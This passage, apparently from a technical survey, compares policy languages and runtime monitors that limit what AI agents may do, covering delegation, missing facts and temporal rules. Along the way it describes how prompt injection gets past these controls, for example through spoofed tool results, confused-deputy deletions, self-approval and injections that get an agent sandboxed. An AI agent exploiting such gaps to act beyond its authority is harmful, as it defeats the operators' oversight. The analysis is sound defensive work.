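Progent can't prevent attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several suitable ones. It also can't handle clicks on a screen, although Shi and colleagues suggest that a future policy could limit an agent to certain regions of the screen. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it misses tools built into the agent. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) measured which actions runtime controls check. They found that a control's coverage depends on its position, because agents can also act by routes that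 bypass it.

Progent's conditions can refer only to a call's arguments and to fixed values, so a policy author expressing R2 would have to list the protected files or recognize them by their paths. The language model partly makes up for this by copying facts into the rules, as it did with "alice". But that name came from a tool's result, which Shi and colleagues assume an attacker may control. If the attacker had changed it to "eve", Progent would have automatically adopted a rule allowing Slack messages only to eve, because that rule is still narrower than one allowing messages to anyone. The solver checks that a new policy adds no permissions, but not that the facts copied into it are true.

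### Values from the identity system and values from the model

In the refund request, the username and role come from the identity system's token, while the model supplies the order number and amount. A prompt injection can change the order number and amount but not the contents of the token.

A rule can rely on some of the values the model supplies in a tool call. If the model passes 450 as the refund amount, the tool pays $450, so the rule can rely on that value. But suppose the tool also takes an argument called item_returned, and the model sets it to true. The item may not have been returned, and paying the refund does not change that. An argument that names the person who approved the refund may also be wrong. Cedar represents all three arguments as typed fields in the context, and its validator checks only their types, so the rule's author has to know which arguments control the tool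 and which are only the model's claims.

Some arguments both determine what a tool does and imply a fact that needs checking. The order number determines which order the tool refunds, but it also suggests that the order belongs to this customer, which the shop's database has to confirm.

Zhu and Wang propose a way to use a model's claims without trusting them. With each call, the agent must submit a structured explanation that includes the purpose, the expected effect, the level of risk and any untrusted content that the call depends on. The server compares these claims with its own records, such as what the user asked for and which policy is in force. If a claim contradicts the records, the server denies the call. If a record is missing, the call goes to a person for review, and the server never fills the gap with the model's claim. For amounts, the condition is

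amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount the user's request allows

If a user asked for a refund of up to $100 and the model claims that its call will refund at most $80, a call to refund $450 fails the first comparison. Other claims can only make the decision stricter. For example, an agent that reports high uncertainty triggers a review.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the server allowed none of the 96 that contained a contradiction that should lead to denial. This mainly confirms that the program follows its specification. In a further test with 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, existing controls for risky actions already kept all 12 from going ahead immediately, and comparing claims with the server's records changed the outcome to denial. The method depends entirely on those records, so if the record of the user's request is wrong, a claim can match it and still be false.

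Records can also become outdated while a call waits for review. Zhu and Wang therefore require the server to reload all the facts and decide again after a person approves a call. They have not yet tested this step.

### When a label is missing

Missing facts are harder to notice than false ones, and policy languages treat them differently. The loan example from Section 1 shows why. As a formula, the rule is

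∀x (¬BadCredit(x) ⇒ Permitted(x, apply for loan))

Under the closed-world assumption, Alice can get past this rule by withholding her credit report. In ordinary first-order logic, failing to prove BadCredit(Alice) does not prove its negation. Neither follows from the environment, so the permission does not follow either.

Halpern and Weissman note that safe stratified Datalog, which many policy languages use, cannot express this rule. In safe Datalog, every variable must occur in a condition without negation, so that the program has a finite list of values to try. Here x occurs only in ¬BadCredit(x). A policy writer can meet the requirement by adding the condition Applicant(x), but this does not protect the bank, because the program then takes Alice from the list of applicants, finds no proof of bad credit and lets her apply as before.

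The same thing can happen with protected files. Suppose builder asks to delete the protected cache file c3, and the file's label fails to load. The outcome depends on the language and on how the author wrote the exception. R1′ is a single rule that permits deleting temporary files unless they are protected, while R1 and R2 split this into a general permission and a separate prohibition.

| Language | R1′ | R1 and R2 |
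|---|---|---|
| Datalog | Allows the deletion | Allows the deletion |
| Lithium | Denies it by default | Allows the deletion |
| Cedar, with the label as a required attribute | Denies it by default | Allows the deletion |

Datalog normally stores protected files as a list. A file whose label failed to load is not on the list, just like a file that was never protected, so the program treats both as unprotected. If c3's label failed to load, ¬Protected(c3) counts as true and R1′ allows the deletion. R2 does not block it, even if the author rewrites R2 to derive a separate fact, Forbidden, that overrides permissions, because c3 is not on the list.

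Lithium applies R1′ only if the environment implies that c3 is not protected, and Cedar skips any rule that tries to read the missing label (Sections 3 and 4). The missing label therefore leaves no permission under R1′, but with the two separate rules it removes only the prohibition.

With R1 and R2, all three languages allow the deletion, so the way the author writes the exception matters as much as the choice of language. Cedar's answer also depends on how the company stores the label. If protected files are those in a folder called "protected", the author might write R1′ with the exception

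```
unless { resource in Folder::"protected" }
```

If the data don't place c3 in this folder, the test is false and causes no error, so Cedar allows the deletion, as Datalog does. Cedar treats a missing attribute as an error, but it makes the closed-world assumption about missing parents in the hierarchy.

In any of these languages, a cautious author can require a positive fact, such as Unprotected(f), before an agent may delete a file. A company with a million files, of which 100 are protected, would then need 999,900 records instead of 100. The closed-world assumption is reasonable for lists that are complete by construction, such as a company's list of registered agents. It is risky if the requester can affect what is on the list, as Alice can by withholding her report. An agent might also affect the list without intending to deceive anyone. For example, if the company stores labels by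 path and builder moves c3 to another folder, the label no longer matches the file.

However, a policy can sometimes permit a request even when information is missing. If one rule lets agents read protected files and another lets them read unprotected files, Lithium permits builder to read c3 even without the label, just as it permits Alice to cry in Section 3. Cedar would skip both rules and deny the request.

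### Conditions that need judgment

Some policy conditions depend on facts that are not in any database. A travel company might let its agent rebook a customer "only if the customer would want this". A policy author can write this condition as a predicate, Wants(c, x), but no program can look up whether it is true.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents a program that checks an organization's logs against privacy rules after the fact. The paper divides predicates into objective ones, which a program can decide from the logs, and subjective ones, which need a person. Each statement is true, false or unknown. The program replaces every statement it can decide with "true" or "false", simplifies the formula and returns the rest, called the residual policy. Garg and colleagues prove that the program always finishes, and that the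 residual policy is equivalent to the original given the logs and contains only statements the logs leave unknown.

For example, suppose the travel agent may rebook customer c on flight x if

ExtraCost(x) ≤ 50 ∧ Wants(c, x)

If the new flight costs $80 more, the first part is false, so the whole condition is false and nobody needs to guess what the customer wants. If it costs $30 more, the first part is true, so the residual policy is just Wants(c, x), which is a single question for a person to answer.

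Garg and colleagues give a longer example in which an office must answer a request for personal information as early as feasible, and within 30 days. Alice requests her medical record on day 3. Bob, who works in the records department, sends her a message on day 11. The log also has an entry for day 7. The program confirms from the log that Bob has the required role and that he met the deadline. An auditor must decide whether the message contained the record, and whether an answer would have been infeasible on day 3 and on day 7.

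Garg and colleagues formalized the 84 clauses on disclosing medical information in the US Privacy Rule, and 578 of the 881 basic statements in their formalization, about two-thirds, are subjective. This at first seems to support the objection that real rules contain too many conditions of this kind for logic to be useful.

They reply that however many statements are subjective, the program finds every case in the logs to which a rule applies, which would be a daunting task for a person. It also settles the objective statements in each case, so the auditor only has to judge the rest. They estimate that organizations could make 402 of the 578 subjective statements objective with a little design work, such as standard message formats. That would leave people to judge 176, about a fifth of all statements. The program could then decide every statement in 17 clauses, at least 80% of the statements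 in 24 others, and none in six.

The reply is convincing for auditors, but the percentages count statements in the text of the law. Garg and colleagues had no data on how often each clause applies in practice, so the share of decisions that need a person could be much higher or lower. Deciding whether a free-text message contains a patient's medical history also takes judgment. A standard format lets the sender record the answer in a tag, but the tag may be wrong, and if the sender is an agent, the tag is another value that the model supplies.

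A monitor has less time than an auditor, so when a subjective condition remains, it has to deny the call or hold it until someone answers. A company might instead ask a second language model whether the customer would want the new flight, but the answer would again be a model's claim, which a prompt injection could influence. Zhu and Wang's treatment of uncertainty suggests a safer design, in which the second model can stop a call or send it to a person but can't approve it.

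Rules about purpose, such as "use the customer's address only to deliver the order", also seem to require knowing what someone was thinking. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes judging behavior instead. An auditor models how someone pursuing only the permitted purpose would act and compares this with the log. If such a person would never have done what the log records, the rule was violated. Otherwise, the auditor can conclude only that the person acted as if obeying the rule, since someone with another purpose might have done the same.

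## Delegation from user to agent to sub-agent

A user who gives an agent a task also gives it some authority, and the agent may pass part of that authority to sub-agents. The simplest delegation rule, R4, lets a sub-agent do whatever the agent that appointed it may do. R4 can apply to its own conclusions, so it covers delegation chains of any length. Lithium excludes such recursive rules. Datalog allows them and still answers single requests quickly, but no program can compare every pair of recursive Datalog policies.

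### Why R4 is outside Lithium

As a clause, R4 is

¬Permitted(a, x) ∨ ¬Appoints(a, b) ∨ Permitted(b, x)

The first and last literals match each other, because a and b can both stand for any agent. Both are therefore bipolar, and R4 is outside Lithium even without any other rule. Suppose that Maya, a user, may delete c1, and that R4 also covers a user's appointment of an agent. Resolution then derives

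¬Appoints(maya, b₁) ∨ Permitted(b₁, delete(c1))

¬Appoints(maya, b₁) ∨ ¬Appoints(b₁, b₂) ∨ Permitted(b₂, delete(c1))

and so on without end, as it did for Alice's boss in Section 3. Each clause covers a chain that is one appointment longer.

A company could set a maximum length and write one rule for each length up to it. If users may delete the files they own, the rule for three appointments is

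Owns(u, f) ∧ Appoints(u, b₁) ∧ Appoints(b₁, b₂) ∧ Appoints(b₂, b₃) ⇒ Permitted(b₃, delete(f))

The condition no longer contains Permitted, so this rule can belong to Lithium. But a request fixes only b₃ and f, which leaves three unconstrained variables. With 1,000 objects, the time bound from Section 3 then contains a factor of 10¹⁸, so Lithium's general guarantee is of no use here. If each agent has only one appointer, a program that follows the chain backward from b₃ would still finish almost immediately.

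Halpern and Weissman acknowledge this shortcoming and illustrate it with a babysitter, who lets Alice do something if both her parents permit it:

∀x (Permitted(Alice, x, Mom) ∧ Permitted(Alice, x, Dad) ⇒ Permitted(Alice, x, Babysitter))

The third argument names the person who gives the permission. Once each parent has a rule that permits Alice something, both conditions are bipolar. The rule also has the unwelcome consequence that if the mother's rules contradict each other, every statement follows, so the babysitter and the father permit everything too.

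Their proposed extension, Lithium⁺, adds an operator Val, where Val(φ) is true if the formula φ is valid. Let E_M and P_M be the mother's environment and policies, and E_D and P_D the father's. The babysitter's rule becomes

∀x (Val(E_M ∧ P_M ⇒ Permitted(Alice, x)) ∧ Val(E_D ∧ P_D ⇒ Permitted(Alice, x)) ⇒ Permitted(Alice, x))

A program can answer each Val as a separate query, so the parents' rules never resolve with the babysitter's. According to Halpern and Weissman, restrictions similar to Lithium's keep the extension tractable.

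Val limits the effect of a contradiction but does not remove it. If the mother's rules are contradictory, they still imply every permission, and only the father's rules limit what Alice may do. A sub-agent usually has only one appointing agent, so if that agent's rules are contradictory, the sub-agent may do anything. A company would therefore still have to check each agent's rules for consistency.

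### Datalog, round by round

In Datalog, R4 is an ordinary rule:

```
may(B, Action, File) :- may(A, Action, File), appoints(A, B).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and capitalized words are variables. Suppose Maya appoints builder, which appoints a sub-agent called cleaner, which appoints another called sweeper. The facts are

```
may(maya, delete, c1).
appoints(maya, builder).
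appoints(builder, cleaner).
appoints(cleaner, sweeper).
```

The program applies the rule to all the facts it has, adds the conclusions and repeats.

1. Maya's permission and her appointment of builder give may(builder, delete, c1).
2. Builder's new permission gives may(cleaner, delete, c1).
3. Cleaner's new permission gives may(sweeper, delete, c1).
4. The fourth round produces nothing new, so the program stops.

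If sweeper now asks to delete c1, the program finds the permission among the derived facts. Resolution ran forever on the same rule because it combined rules without regard to the facts. Datalog applies a rule only to names that occur in the facts or rules. There are finitely many of these, so evaluation stops even when the facts contain a loop. *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable* (Shmueli, 1993) gives an example with links from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 back to 1, and from 4 to 5. The rules for reachability derive ten pairs and then stop.

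For fixed rules, computing the permissions takes time polynomial in the number of facts. A well-written program passes each permission along each appointment at most once. With 1,000 appointments and 10,000 combinations of action and file, computing all permissions takes at most ten million steps, and checking a request for one action on one file takes at most a thousand.

If the rules are part of the input, the worst-case running time is exponential. With m names, a predicate with r arguments has up to mʳ possible facts, and a rule with v variables has up to mᵛ substitutions. When the rules are fixed, r and v are constants, but when the rules are part of the input, r and v can grow with it. The problem is then EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Cutler and colleagues therefore rate Rego's worst case as exponential, although they expect typical policies to take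 polynomial time. A company that writes its own rules can keep r and v small. If it accepts rules from other parties, it should limit both.

### Flattened actions and missing prohibitions

In the Datalog rule, delete(c1) has become two separate arguments, delete and c1. Datalog requires this because derived facts may not contain function terms. If they could, the rule that anyone who may read a file or folder may also read the folder above it could use the function parent from Section 2 to produce new permissions forever. Shmueli proves that once function terms are allowed, no program can always decide whether a query could ever have an answer.

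Flattening makes R4 longer. The variable x in R4 stands for any action, however many objects it involves. Deleting involves one file, but copying a file between servers involves a file and two servers, so permissions for copying need a predicate with more arguments. The policy author then has to repeat R4 for each number of arguments or fill the unused places with dummy values.

Prohibitions are a more serious gap. A Datalog rule written as a clause has exactly one literal that is not negated, its conclusion, but every literal in R2 is negated. Datalog treats such a clause as a question, in this case "Is there an agent that may delete a protected file?" A company can run this query on its current records to get a list of violations, but the clause does not forbid anything and cannot contradict a permission.

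### Comparing recursive policies

Recursion causes the most difficulty in policy analysis. Shmueli proved that no program can decide, for every pair of Datalog queries, whether one always returns all the answers of the other, or whether the two are equivalent. So no program can decide in general whether a new recursive policy allows everything the old one did, or whether it allows anything the old one did not.

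The proof turns grammars into rules. A context-free grammar is a set of replacement rules that generate strings, for example all strings made of some number of d's followed by equally many h's. Suppose a company distinguishes deputy appointments from helper appointments and accepts a chain if it consists of some number of deputy appointments followed by equally many helper appointments:

```
ok(A, C) :- deputy(A, B), helper(B, C).
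ok(A, D) :- deputy(A, B), ok(B, C), helper(C, D).
```

The first rule accepts the chain dh. The second takes an accepted chain and adds one d in front and one h at the end. Shmueli's construction (simplified here) translates other context-free grammars in the same way.

Suppose two policies come from two grammars. If the second grammar generates every string that the first does, the second policy accepts every chain of appointments that the first accepts. If not, a company could have a chain that spells a string only the first grammar generates, and only the first policy would accept it. Comparing the policies would therefore settle whether one grammar generates every string that another does, which is known to be undecidable.

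It also follows that no program can always tell whether deleting a condition from a rule would change the policy, a result that Shmueli credits to Gaifman. But a program can decide whether a Datalog policy could ever allow anything. If the rules mention no particular names, the program can evaluate them once on facts about a single invented name, with every stored predicate true of it. This is enough because any derivation from other facts still works when the invented name replaces every name in them.

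The theorem rules out a comparison tool that works for all recursive policies, but a company may not need one. *Decidability and undecidability of equivalence for linear Datalog* (1992) criticizes the early undecidability proofs for needing highly nonlinear rules or an unbounded number of linear ones. R4 is linear, meaning that it has at most one recursive condition, so those proofs leave open whether a tool could compare policies whose only recursive rule is R4. If the company fixes a maximum chain length, it can replace R4 with nonrecursive rules, and comparison becomes decidable. It can also evaluate both policies on its current records and compare the results, but the comparison may not hold once those records change.

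### A chain in Cedar

Cedar keeps policies comparable by leaving the recursion to the application. A schema can let agents have users or other agents as parents, so that sweeper is below cleaner, cleaner below builder and builder below Maya. The application stores the set of everything above each agent. If each file also has an owner attribute, one rule covers the owner and the whole chain:

```
permit (
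  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_file",
  resource
) when { principal in resource.owner };
```

When sweeper asks to delete one of Maya's files, Cedar finds Maya in sweeper's stored set of ancestors and allows the deletion. The analyses from Section 4 still work and cover every possible hierarchy.

This is weaker than R4 because the author has to build the chain into each rule. If the condition were `resource.owner == principal`, Maya could delete her files but her agents could not. A rule that tests Maya's department would not give her agents permission either, since attributes do not pass down the hierarchy. R4 would pass on both permissions without changes to the original rules.

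Cedar also cannot determine how long a chain is, because the stored set contains cleaner, builder and Maya but not their order or their distance from sweeper. To limit the length, the application would have to store it as an attribute of each agent. The application must also prevent loops, which Datalog handles without difficulty.

### Passing on only part of an authority

R4 passes on everything. If builder may delete databases and appoints a sub-agent to summarize log files, the sub-agent may delete databases too. In first-order logic, the company cannot fix this with an exception, because R4 is equivalent to

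∀a∀b∀x (¬Permitted(b, x) ∧ Appoints(a, b) ⇒ ¬Permitted(a, x))

A rule that forbids the sub-agent, cleaner, to delete databases therefore also forbids builder and Maya to delete them. If another rule permits Maya to delete them, the policy is contradictory. A Cedar hierarchy avoids this problem because a forbid rule for everything in Agent::"cleaner" applies to cleaner and the agents below it, and doesn't change builder's permissions.

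A better delegation rule passes on only what the appointing agent chooses. The monitor then has to know who made each statement. DeTreville (2002), in *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language*, adds this to Datalog with the word "says". Each participant has its own Datalog program and a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs a statement with its private key, and when another participant imports the statement, Binder marks it with the signer's public key. With names in place of keys, a company could write

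```
may(B, Action, File) :-
  may(A, Action, File),
  A says may(B, Action, File).
```

Suppose the monitor has established that builder may delete c1, and builder signs the statement that cleaner may delete c1. Cleaner gets this permission and no others. If builder also signs a statement that cleaner may delete the customer database, that statement has no effect unless builder may delete the database. Under this rule, an agent at the end of a chain may do only what everyone before it in the chain may do.

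An imported statement has no effect until a local rule refers to it. In DeTreville's example, a service accepts statements from a company's personnel office about who works there. The office can also sign rules, such as one that accepts a subsidiary's statements about its own staff. The service can then combine the certificates without asking the office about each employee. The requester can also work out the derivation and submit it, so that the service only has to check the steps. For a monitor that handles many agents, this would move much of the work to the agents.

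Binder is monotonic, so adding a statement never removes a conclusion. A requester therefore cannot gain access by withholding a statement, as Alice did with her credit report in Section 1.

### Limiting further delegation

Maya may trust builder to choose a sub-agent but not want that sub-agent to choose another. SecPAL, a language that Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2007), in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, developed at Microsoft Research, gives a delegator this control. In their main example, Alice asks a computing cluster to analyze data on a file server. The server's decision depends on three assertions:

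1. The file server gives Alice read access to the folder /project.
2. Alice lets the cluster read the subfolder /project/data until a certain date.
3. FileServer says x can say∞ y can read a file, if x can read a folder that contains the file and the file is not confidential.

The third assertion lets Alice share what she can read, so the cluster can read /project/data until the date she set. The cluster's access is narrower in scope and shorter in time than Alice's own. The symbol ∞ means that the cluster can share the data in turn, for instance with one of its machines, which it could not do if the symbol were 0. Becker and colleagues point out that Lithium cannot express a right that its holders can pass on in this way.

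Nested statements set other limits. Bob may name friends of Alice and authorize one further person to do so if

Alice says Bob can say₀ x is a friend

Alice says Bob can say₀ x can say₀ y is a friend

If Bob authorizes Charlie, Charlie can name friends but cannot pass this authority on to Doris.

Two other languages, XrML and Delegation Logic, let a policy author limit delegation depth with a number, but Becker and colleagues show that Charlie can get around the limit. He invents a predicate, "is a friend2", and declares that anyone who is a friend2 is a friend. Then he authorizes Doris to say who is a friend2. The limit applied only to the original predicate, so Doris can decide who counts as Alice's friend. SecPAL prevents this by requiring that Charlie's statement follow from his own assertions alone, whatever predicates he uses.

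A limit on delegation depth controls whose signatures count, but not who influences the signer. No policy language can stop Charlie from asking Doris for names and signing them himself, and a sub-agent that may not delegate can likewise carry out whatever another agent asks.

Becker and colleagues also show how to limit who can pass on authority. In their example, everyone who does so must have an email address at a particular company. A company could similarly require every agent in a delegation chain to be listed in its registry.

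SecPAL programs translate into a form of Datalog, and queries take time polynomial in the size of the data. SecPAL allows negation in queries but not in assertions. A company can use negation in a query to enforce a prohibition by recording "x has no access" as an ordinary fact and allowing a request only if the server can derive access and cannot derive "no access". Both Binder and SecPAL allow recursive rules, so comparing policies in either language has the same limits as in Datalog.

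### Acting for a user or in one's own right

Suppose cleaner works for both Maya and Lee. Under R4, it has both users' permissions all the time. If a document in Lee's task contains a prompt injection that tells cleaner to delete Maya's files, the monitor allows the deletion because cleaner has Maya's permissions. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses one party's authority to carry out another party's request. Placing cleaner below both users in a Cedar hierarchy has the same effect.

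SecPAL's "can act as" is equally broad. If the file server says that one machine can act as the cluster, everything it says about the cluster also holds for that machine. This is useful when the machines are interchangeable, but it would give an agent that serves two users the combined permissions of both.

The request must therefore identify whom the agent is acting for. Halpern and Weissman suggest a predicate As(e, r), meaning that e is acting in role r. For example, Alice may sign the budget only as department chair. A company could add As(cleaner, maya) to the environment when Maya's task starts and remove it when the task ends. This fails if cleaner works on Maya's and Lee's tasks at the same time, because As(cleaner, maya) and As(cleaner, lee) are both true. The permission must be tied to a particular task or session, not just to an agent.

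An agent can also act in its own right, for example when it cleans up temporary files every night under R1 without any user's request. When the same agent works for Maya, its own permissions should not be added to hers. Otherwise Maya could have it delete files that she may not delete herself. A cautious company would allow an action x on her behalf only if

Permitted(maya, x) ∧ Permitted(cleaner, x)

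Cedar can express particular cases of this, such as a rule that requires the user to own the file and the agent to belong to a cleanup group. The application has to get the user's identity from the login system and supply it in the context.

### AgentCap's capability tokens

A capability is an unforgeable object that carries a specific permission, introduced as a remedy for confused deputies. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capabilities to agents that use MCP tools. Before each tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and sets an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. Because the token names the session, cleaner cannot use a token from Lee's session in Maya's.

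The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- The agent is not in a sandbox.
- The tool is in the catalog.
- Sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, do not come only from untrusted content.
- The policy permits the declared purpose for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any tokens that this one requires.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

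The declared purpose prevents the agent from using a token for any other purpose. It is not evidence of good intentions, because the model supplies it.

An agent can delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between agents of those types. Let a, r, b, e and d be the parent token's action, resource, budget, expiry time and remaining delegation depth, and let the primed letters be the child's. The child token must satisfy

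a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose builder holds a token for deleting files in the cache folder, with a budget of five calls, 30 seconds left and a depth of 2. It can give cleaner a token with three calls, 20 seconds and a depth of 1. Cleaner can then give sweeper a token with one call, 10 seconds and a depth of 0, so sweeper can't delegate further. When sweeper uses its token, the gateway works back to the token that the engine issued, checking each token's signature and limits and whether anyone has revoked it.

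Checking delegation needs no recursive rule, because the agent presents a finite chain and ordinary code compares a few values at each step. A three-level chain took a median of 151 microseconds to check.

The equation r′ = r is stricter than it needs to be. Builder cannot turn its token for the cache folder into a token for c1 alone, as Alice could when she shared only part of her project folder in SecPAL. It would have to obtain a token for c1 first and delegate that. The budget condition may be too weak. It compares each child only with its parent, so builder could give two sub-agents five calls each. To prevent this, the gateway would have to count all of these calls against builder's budget.

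Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark from Section 5, and on a similar benchmark called InjecAgent. They ran each test once.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Loss of success on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
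| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o and no attacks, agents completed 78% of the tasks under AgentCap and 68% under Progent. A language model wrote Progent's policies during the test, while Suresh and Gao prepared AgentCap's in advance from the descriptions of the tools and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which system would do better with equally good policies. The attacks that still succeeded targeted the agent's written answer instead of a tool, or used arguments or data fields that the policy had left unprotected.

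These benchmarks measure protection against prompt injection and provide little evidence about delegation. To test delegation, Suresh and Gao wrote separate scenarios in which agents tried nine times to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts. This confirms that the program enforces its rules, but it does not show how often real chains of agents would need rights that the rules exclude.

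AgentCap also includes an analyzer that checks the policy before use. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it checked all 28 pairs and found that no agent could hold both access to sensitive data and a channel for sending it out. It also found that no agent could delete a customer record, because deletion required a token that the policy did not allow in combination with the deletion capability. These checks always finish because the catalog is finite. They do not compare two policies, a problem that recursion makes undecidable.

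AgentCap's tokens are JSON Web Tokens, a standard format for signed claims. MCP's authorization specification builds on OAuth, a standard that lets an application access an account without the user's password. According to Suresh and Gao, the specification covers access to a server and verification that a token is meant for that server, but it does not standardize ways to limit the purpose of a single call or the origin of its arguments, or to forbid certain combinations of permissions. They list Agentic JWT, SAGA and a 2025 position paper by South and colleagues among recent work on delegation and communication between agents. AgentCap does not yet cover agents and servers that belong to different organizations, which Binder and SecPAL were designed to handle.

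### Revoking authority

If all appointments are in one database, revocation is simple. When Maya dismisses builder, the company deletes the fact appoints(maya, builder) and evaluates the Datalog rules again. The rules no longer derive any agent's permission from Maya's, so builder, cleaner and sweeper lose theirs. If Maya had also appointed cleaner directly, cleaner and sweeper would keep their permissions through that appointment. In Cedar, the application has to update the stored set of every agent below builder. If it misses sweeper, sweeper can still delete Maya's files.

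Signed statements are harder to withdraw because the recipient keeps a copy. Withdrawal is even harder in Binder because the language is monotonic, so no later statement can cancel an earlier one. DeTreville describes three mechanisms that could be added to the language to allow withdrawal.

- Each statement can have an expiry date, and conclusions expire with the statements they depend on. Until then, a dismissed agent keeps its authority.
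- A rule can demand a fresh statement for each use. The monitor may then have to contact the signer while the agent waits.
- A statement can refer to a shared record that changes from "valid" to "invalid" when someone revokes it. DeTreville calls this kind of support for changing data "problematical".

AgentCap gives tokens short expiry times and checks whether they have been revoked. In its banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer. Because the gateway checks every token in a chain, revoking builder's token also disables the tokens that cleaner and sweeper derived from it.

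AgentCap can also revoke tokens automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every denied or abnormal call reduces the score by 30%, to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. With the default thresholds, AgentCap removes the agent's write permissions after the second such call, then revokes all its tokens and puts it in a sandbox after the third. Each normal call raises the score by 1% of the distance to 1.

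Sandboxing an agent after three denied calls stops one that repeatedly tries forbidden actions, but not one whose first harmful call satisfies the policy. An attacker could also use this rule to disable an agent. A prompt injection that provokes three denied calls would put builder in a sandbox and interrupt Maya's task, even though AgentCap blocked all three.

Appointing or dismissing an agent changes permissions, so a company also has to consider what a sequence of these changes could lead to (Section 8).

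## Rules about order, counts and running totals

R5 lets an agent delete a database only if a person approved that deletion within the past hour, and at most three times a day. Both conditions depend on earlier events, which the request does not contain. Suppose a person approves the deletion of a database called logs at 9:00, and builder asks to delete it at 9:40. R5 permits this request, but it would not permit the same request without the approval. A rule that depends only on the request would give the same result in both cases.

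If the application keeps the history and supplies the relevant facts, as in Sections 3 and 4, R5 becomes an ordinary Cedar condition:

```
when {
  context.approved_in_past_hour &&
  context.deletions_today < 3
}
```

Cedar can decide and analyze this rule like any other. But the application's code now determines whether the approval has to name the same database and whether a failed deletion counts toward the three. These choices are no longer in the policy, and Cedar's analysis does not cover them. With temporal policy languages, rule authors can write them in the policy again.

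### Formulas about a trace

Metric first-order temporal logic extends first-order logic with operators that refer to other moments in a trace, the ordered record of an agent's requests and their outcomes. "Metric" means that the operators can carry time limits. A monitor that decides permissions needs only the operators about the past. The following trace has five events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
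| 9:00 | Approved(logs) |
| 9:10 | Approved(test) |
| 9:40 | Delete(logs) |
| 9:50 | Delete(sales) |
| 10:15 | Delete(test) |

Here Approved(d) means that a person approves the deletion of database d, and Delete(d) means that builder requests it. The formula ◆₆₀ Approved(d) is true at a given moment if Approved(d) occurred at most 60 minutes earlier. The first half of R5 then requires, at every moment and for every d,

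Delete(d) ⇒ ◆₆₀ Approved(d)

At 9:40 the formula is true, because the approval for logs is 40 minutes old. At 9:50 it is false, because neither of the two approvals from the past hour is for sales. Without the variable d, the rule could only require that there had been some approval, and builder could delete sales based on an approval for logs. At 10:15 the formula is false again, because the approval for test is 65 minutes old.

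A second operator, "since", can express that an approval is still unused. The formula φ S₆₀ ψ is true if ψ was true at some moment in the past 60 minutes and φ has been true at every later moment up to now. So

¬Delete(logs) S₆₀ Approved(logs)

is true at 9:00 and 9:10 and becomes false at 9:40, when builder asks to delete logs. This is a trap for policy authors. If a rule required the formula at the moment of the request, it would forbid every deletion, because the request under decision is itself part of the trace.

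### R5 in Dogwood

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds temporal conditions to Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and forbid rules still override permit rules. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. The most important ones are

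- `formerly within`, which tests whether an event occurred in a time window;
- `since within`, which tests whether a condition has held since an event in the window;
- `count` and `sum`, which add up matching events or the values of one of their fields.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event for tool calls: a request event when the request is authorized, a response event when the tool completes the call successfully, and an error event when the policy denies the call or the tool cannot complete it. All three include the call's arguments, and a response event also includes the tool's results.

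Suppose the company has one tool that deletes databases and another that asks a person for approval and returns the answer. R5 becomes two rules:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DbTool___delete_database",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"DbTool___ask_approval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.database: context.input.database,
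      output.approved: true
    }
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DbTool___delete_database",
  resource
) when temporal {
  exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"DbTool___delete_database"::request{
          eventResource: resource
        } && tp(t)))) == n
    && n > 3
};
```

In the first rule, `input.database` belongs to the earlier approval and `context.input.database` to the current request, so setting them equal serves the same purpose as the variable d. In the second rule, t ranges over the moments when a deletion request occurred, and n is the number of those moments. The count includes the current request, so the rule stops the fourth deletion.

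The first rule tests `output.approved`, which the approval tool returns. An argument would be less trustworthy, because the model supplies it. A sample policy for a private bank in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* tests whether the `status` argument of an approval call was "approved". If the agent itself can call that tool, it can approve its own trades.

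This version of the rule also settles what R5 left open. Approval is now enough if the daily limit allows the deletion. "A day" means the past 24 hours, so an agent cannot delete three databases just before midnight and three more just after. A limit that resets at midnight would need another mechanism, although InfoQ lists windows tied to clock time among Dogwood's planned features.

Cedar still makes the final decision. Dogwood replaces each temporal condition with a field in the request's context, and before each decision its interpreter works out the field's value from the recorded events. For R5, Cedar sees something like

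permit when { context.t1 }

forbid when { context.t2 }

where t1 is true if there was a matching approval and t2 is true if this is at least the fourth request. This is the same arrangement as the application that supplied `approved_in_past_hour`, except that a general interpreter now derives the fields from a written rule.

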